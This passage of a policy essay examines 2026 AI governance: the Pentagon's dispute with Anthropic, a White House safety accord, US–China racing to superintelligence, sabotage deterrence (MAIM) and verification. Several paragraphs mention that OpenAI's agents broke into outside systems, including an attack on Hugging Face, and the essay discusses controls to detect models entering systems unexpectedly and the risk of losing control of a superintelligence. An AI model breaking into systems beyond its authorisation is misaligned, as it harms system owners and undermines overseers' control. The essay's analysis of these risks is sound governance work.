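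OpenAI claims to have secured similar limits without a dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which the company says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". If the department accepted such binding limits from OpenAI, it can't have objected to Anthropic's simply because they were limits. That would strengthen Lin's view that officials were punishing public criticism.

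But OpenAI's limits could be weaker than they sound. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" adds nothing to existing law if it covers only surveillance that is already illegal. Such a ban would not stop the department from analysing location records the government had bought lawfully, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. The contract would have to define the term and specify who decides whether a use falls under it. Even strict limits at OpenAI would achieve little if xAI accepted the department's original clause, since the department could use Grok for whatever OpenAI prohibited.

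### Who gets the strongest cyber models

While the department was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for the model. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei had talks at the White House that the company described as productive. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy the model around then, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

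If those reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using an Anthropic model while the department argued in court that the company was too dangerous to have in its supply chain. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an isolated test that posed no risk to military operations, but Lin found no evidence from the government that explained the NSA's use of the model.

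Anthropic decided who received Mythos, a choice that would normally belong to a public authority. Suppose the model finds a flaw in software that every bank uses. An American bank with early access can repair its systems immediately, while a Brazilian bank without it has to wait for the software's maker to issue an update. The Brazilian government has no say in who gets access and may not know that the flaw exists. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported. Both companies had good reason to keep such tools from criminals, but neither had to justify its list of recipients to anyone outside the company.

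The US government can overrule a developer's decisions about who gets a dangerous model, as its order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed in June.

Trump also signed an executive order that month creating a framework for the government to test the most advanced models before release, for up to a month. Newsday reported that developers could decline to take part. According to *Broadband Breakfast*, the NSA is responsible for the testing. The agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so if a new model discovers a software flaw, the NSA could tell the company that makes the software or keep the flaw secret for its own operations.

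The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected in September that the framework was confidential and gave the federal government priority access. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials are restraining the companies or becoming privileged customers. The NSA might ask a developer to delay a model because the model could attack power stations, which would be a check on the company, or because the agency wanted to use it before anyone else. The public would see the same delay in either case. Forethought's proposal to share restricted systems with several independent bodies would help, because a court or congressional committee with access could tell which reason was real.

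### Influence over legislation

The executive order also raises the question of how much the industry influences its own regulation. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access before release instead of a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had postponed the signing because he worried that such a policy would weaken America's technological lead. Developers benefited from the change, but that doesn't show that they caused it, because Trump already believed that regulation helps China and would have needed little persuasion from lobbyists.

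Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a repeated and deliberate pattern of favourable decisions, and a shorter testing period is only one such decision. The government also banned Anthropic from military work and forced the company to disable two products, so Anthropic hadn't captured the government. The industry as a whole could still be getting what it wants, particularly if other companies gain Anthropic's customers.

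AI companies and their investors also funded groups with opposing policies in the 2026 midterm campaign. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. The donors did not act as a single interest, but voters who wanted neither position had no comparably funded group to represent them.

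Counting how many supported candidates won would not show how much influence the money had. A committee that supports 20 candidates who each already have an 80% chance of winning can expect 16 victories even if its advertising has no effect. Its influence might be greater in races where it spends nothing, because a legislator who has seen a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide not to introduce an AI bill. That decision would not appear in any election result. Comparing how similar legislators vote before and after such spending, and looking at which bills they drop, would provide better evidence.

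Companies may sometimes want regulation. In an October letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI supported annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls". Such support is hard to interpret because a law's details determine whom it helps. One California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. A developer could support that bill mainly for the legal protection. Another bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Those rules would restrain auditors, which would make their approval worth more to people other than the developer.

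A company that only wanted to look responsible would probably support audits but oppose any penalty for failing them, so it is worth watching how developers respond when a regulator tries to penalize them. On November 16, less than a month after OpenAI's letter, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair. Whatever the merits of the case, it shows that California can still refuse what its most prominent AI developer wants.

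People who move between government and industry are another source of influence. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense. Former officials help a company understand what the military needs, and may help it resist improper requests because they know how officials make them. But officials who hope for a job with a supplier have less reason to be strict with it. We can't tell from one career which effect is stronger.

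### The White House accord

On September 29, four days after it lost in the appeals court, Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

At the meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to dates for putting it into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises the White House's statement:

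| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that detect models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

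These steps respond to a known problem, as OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that summer. An auditor with good access might discover such behaviour sooner. But each company will hire its own auditor, so one that finds too much could lose a client. Financial auditors face the same conflict, and in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect them. The White House's statement mentions no comparable body for AI auditors.

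The commitments also address AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but most of the danger from an alliance between a company and a president comes from systems that follow instructions. A model that helped the government identify protesters would not be entering any system unexpectedly. The listed duties all fall on the companies, and none requires the government to disclose how it uses their models or to accept a company's refusal.

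On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has staff who understand secret technology and can judge threats from abroad. But the agencies he oversees will probably want the most capable models for their own work, so he may have to choose between restraining a developer and keeping it as a supplier. An overseer from outside the intelligence agencies would have less expertise but also less reason to be lenient.

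The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could restrain the companies more directly. An official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't explain why the inquiry started. Unlike the accord, an inquiry can lead to an order that a court will enforce. It can also put pressure on a company that has displeased the president, even if the FTC never brings a case. To judge whether the FTC is enforcing the law or applying political pressure, outsiders would need to know whether it treats a critic such as Anthropic more harshly than companies that cooperated with the military.

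### How China's government deals with its developers

In China the government has much stronger tools for making companies comply. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on political content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must submit to a security assessment. The state also buys small stakes in companies, with special rights attached. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

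The best-known conflict involved Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public in what would have been the largest such sale in history. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its position in the market.

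Trump's administration punished Anthropic soon after its leader, Dario Amodei, had criticised officials, much as China's government had punished Ma's company. But Amodei continued to publish essays on AI policy, and Anthropic sued the government and won one of its two cases, whereas Ma had no realistic chance of persuading a Chinese court to overrule the Communist Party.

Chinese companies don't always obey the government at once. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. Two years later, after the crackdown, Ant began sharing such data with the central bank itself. A Chinese company can therefore delay and bargain, but it has little chance of winning a dispute that the leadership considers important.

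Companies can benefit from this arrangement too. Beraja and colleagues found that government purchases of facial-recognition AI stimulated innovation among the suppliers. Chinese developers and the state may therefore cooperate because both gain, not only because the companies fear punishment. The result for citizens is much the same, because neither profit nor fear gives a supplier a reason to refuse surveillance work.

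### Two readings of 2026

The American events can be read as a case of companies and the government restraining each other. Anthropic kept its two limits even though this harmed it considerably, a judge ruled most of the government's response illegal, and a state sued OpenAI. None of this would have happened if the companies and the government had already merged their interests.

Companies and the government may instead be growing closer, and the dispute with Anthropic may have sped this up. The department replaced a reluctant supplier with more willing ones. The NSA tests new models under confidential rules, and the largest developers have signed an agreement that places no obligations on the government. Companies that cooperate get contracts and early warning of official concerns, and the government gets early access to their best systems.

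Both readings can be true if the government uses conflict with one company to secure cooperation from the rest. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. If other developers now avoid criticizing the government publicly, there could be fewer disputes because the first one deterred them. The table suggests evidence that would help distinguish genuine restraint from this kind of cooperation.

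| Evidence | Would suggest mutual restraint | Would suggest growing cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Full terms of military contracts | The limits go beyond existing law, and an outside body can investigate breaches | The limits restate existing law, or officials can waive them |
| Treatment of a company that refuses a use | It loses that contract but keeps its other business | Agencies with no stake in the dispute also drop it |
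| Delays to new models | They fall on friendly and critical companies alike | They fall mainly on critics |
| Auditors' findings | The public sees them, including findings about government use | Only the companies and the administration see them |
| Access to the strongest cyber models | Courts, legislators and state governments can use them too | Only selected companies and federal security agencies can |

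The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the pessimistic reading of the second row, although Lin's ruling makes a repeat harder. The NSA and NASA's reported use of Mythos complicates that reading, because it suggests that a company with a sufficiently good model can keep some government customers even after the president has denounced the company. That is encouraging if the developer wants to refuse surveillance work, but less so if it wants to escape regulation, because the government would find it just as hard to do without the model.

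Most of the other evidence is secret. Congress could obtain some of it by requiring the department to report every limit in its AI contracts and every exception it grants. If Google or OpenAI turned down a similar request and kept the rest of its government work, companies would also have better reason to believe they could refuse safely. If no developer refuses anything, people outside government won't know whether officials have stopped making improper requests or companies have started granting them.

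## Does a national lead prevent domination or provoke it?

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the United States and China to stop together. Both expect very advanced AI to give whoever controls it enormous power over everyone else. They disagree about whether trying to build it first would make a country safer.

The case for a lead has official support in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing and identifies four beliefs behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends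 on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will. Acting on the last belief can make it true, because a country that speeds up out of fear gives its rival a reason to do the same (the security dilemma).

### What a decisive advantage requires

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". A country could be far ahead in software, trade and conventional weapons and still lack such an advantage, because a nuclear-armed rival could threaten to destroy its cities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the leader's AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and improve so abruptly that nobody else could respond in time. If it improved gradually, rivals would build similar systems or interfere before the lead became decisive.

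Overcoming deterrence means defeating every part of a rival's arsenal at about the same time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, deceive the rival's commanders, and shoot down any remaining missiles. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads. An attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 10, and a defence that stopped 90% of those would still let one through on average. One warhead can destroy a city, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would accept such a loss even in a war it expected to win. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation without alerting its rival.

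A country could dominate others even if their nuclear arsenals still worked. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance". One state could, for example, use a cyberweapon to suddenly wreck another's power grid and water supply. As in Amodei's example of a drone swarm, the victim might be unwilling to respond with nuclear weapons. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would depend on an ally's promise to use its own.

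### A six-month lead at two speeds

Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's. If both keep advancing at the present rate, the gap stays at six months. Now suppose the leader automates AI research and starts progressing ten times as fast, and the follower does the same six months later. The table measures progress in months of work at the old speed, counted from the point where a country automates its research.

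| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap | Gap if neither speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 6 |

In half a year, the gap between leader and follower grows from six months of progress to five years. It then stops growing, because the follower has sped up too. The follower still reaches each level of capability six calendar months after the leader, so the leader has only about half a year to turn much better AI into power that its rival can't undo. That might be long enough to prepare a cyberattack, but perhaps not to build a fleet of submarine-hunting drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

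The example assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower stole the leader's model in the third month, it could close most of the gap at once, though it would need enough chips to use the model well. On the other hand, if automated research kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing.

Governments would also have less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

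### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence, but argue that those premises are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have to treat an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it succeeded, hoping that the war would stay limited. Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, because a project of that size would need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. If the leading country stopped its rivals from keeping up by stealing its research, they would have more reason to attack.

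Nuclear weapons discourage a first strike because the victim can usually retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize for which a strike would be worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from striking itself. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 910. A country with well-hidden submarines can therefore wait, because a strike against it would probably fail. But a country that lost a race to AGI would have no comparable deterrent, since in this model the winner dominates it in every field.

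This explains why a follower might want to attack early, but not why it would expect to survive the response. Even before its AI is ready, the leader can retaliate with its ordinary nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game in which countries that were losing the race regularly went to war, but the players weren't risking their own cities. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back. An attack is therefore a serious possibility, but the leader's success wouldn't automatically lead to one.

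Anyone who controlled an AI that could defeat every foreign army could probably overpower their own country's institutions too. A race would make such a takeover more likely, because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret, giving legislators and the public little chance to decide whom it should obey. A country that raced to protect its democracy from China might therefore lose it to the people who ran the project. If nobody could control the system, it would threaten its makers as much as anyone else.

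All this applies more to a race for superintelligence than to ordinary technological competition. Katzke and Futerman think the United States can pursue a general lead over China without racing for superintelligence, though a rival may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Whether restraint is rational

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The illustrative numbers below show how much one country values each outcome. The first column is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of a view they reject.

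| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a country in the trust dilemma thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the country should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even quite unreliable inspections could then be good enough. But this depends heavily on how bad a race would be. If the country valued mutual restraint at 3 instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would make holding back the better choice.

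Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races despite the danger. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, which is difficult but much easier than making China completely trustworthy.

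### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely less on trust. They argue that the United States and China can already prevent each other from dominating through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on the project. It could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The leader could put its data centre underground, but building it there would take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

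If both governments took the threat seriously, neither would gain much by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff would give the governments time to agree on inspections and eventually to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

Critics doubt that a rival could find out in time. In the six-month example, it would have to discover the automated research and do serious damage before the six months were up. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MAIM assumes governments can detect and interrupt AI progress early enough to stop smarter-than-human systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy, since an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give access to most companies. Intercepted messages might reveal what researchers were working on, but a government would still have to judge how close they were to succeeding.

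A state threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would also have to decide what justified an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work for AI. "Autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, and one participant warned that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections, which could distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service, though inspectors would still need a definition of such a bid.

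The most serious worry is escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that destroying data centres would be a dramatic step beyond current US-China relations, and that even sabotage has usually happened in wartime. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They also prefer cyberattacks that look like ordinary faults, which could avoid a crisis but won't deter anyone if the victim mistakes them for bugs.

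Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable. If they are right, the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, and agreed thresholds would at least make an attack less of a surprise. But deterrence would last only while both sides stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, but the United States left that treaty in 2002. A government that feared sabotage would also want to vet and monitor everyone who worked on AI, which could strengthen the security services its citizens most need to restrain.

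### What export controls have achieved

Since 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Forethought estimates that China has about a ninth of America's AI computing power. Yet China's leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The controls may have stopped China from building as many data centres as it wanted, but they haven't kept its developers far behind.

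It is hard to know how much of the hardware gap the controls caused, because American companies would probably have spent more anyway. The controls may have worked even though the gap in models is small, since Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up completely. They could also matter more once AI does most AI research, because a country with fewer chips could run fewer automated researchers. This gives people who expect an intelligence explosion more reason to support the controls than the present gap suggests, and China more reason to resent them.

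Chinese companies can avoid some of the restrictions by renting chips abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to prevent this. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. The exemption protects American cloud providers, but it also makes the government rely on them to verify who their customers are.

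American policy on chip exports is also unsettled. According to HeadTopics, Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips will have overtaken them. Treasury Secretary Bessent has complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia exports. A lead that depends on export controls could shrink if the president wanted a trade deal.

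China's reaction somewhat supports the view that seeking a lead provokes rivals, though so far the conflict is economic. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States would expire later that month. Each country can damage the other's chip supply, which makes both more eager to become self-sufficient and could leave them with less to lose from a later confrontation.

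### What inspectors could verify

An agreement to limit AI would need to cover chips, data centres and the work the chips do. Existing methods are best at finding large physical objects.

| What to check | What works now | What doesn't work reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and export licences show where many chips first went | Tracing chips that owners smuggled or resold |
| Data centres | Satellites can see large sites, and nuclear inspectors already use tamper-evident cameras | Finding a project that spreads its work across many small sites |
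| Training runs | Inspectors can read logs and question staff if the host lets them in | Proving what a chip did without revealing secrets |

A trusted server could estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 300 kilometres away. Using several servers could narrow down the chip's location further. Hendrycks and colleagues say that manufacturers could add this feature through firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, and that Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary security features. But firmware wouldn't stop every smuggler, and China would have little reason to trust a system controlled by an American company.

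Inspectors also have to learn enough to catch cheating without learning so much that the host feels threatened. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, consider this trade-off the main reason arms control is rare. It is easiest to manage when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't part of the wider economy. Most AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would meet both, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result.

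Monitoring from outside is more convincing for one huge training run than for automated research. A data centre full of AI systems doing research could look like one that answers customers' questions, and better methods could make both kinds of data centre smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspector read the code and report only whether the site was keeping to the rules. They call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and each would worry that the other had given it a secret loyalty.

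### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments are a long way from inspections, but they have started talking. In September 2026 their trade negotiators had what China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive exchanges. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue isn't a negotiation over whether to build AI far smarter than people.

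On November 10 Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met on November 19, within the deadline. The new American chip rule took effect the same day. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and a call from Xi for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and it isn't clear whether their experts have exchanged any testing methods.

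Bessent also told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also much harder to check. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute would still count as involved in each decision, and another country couldn't tell from a drone strike whether anyone had approved it.

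The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems without orders, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere in the summer of 2026, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it, which would be more likely if the two governments had already reported smaller incidents honestly, including embarrassing ones. Trump and Xi expect to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would give them another chance to settle how the channel will work.
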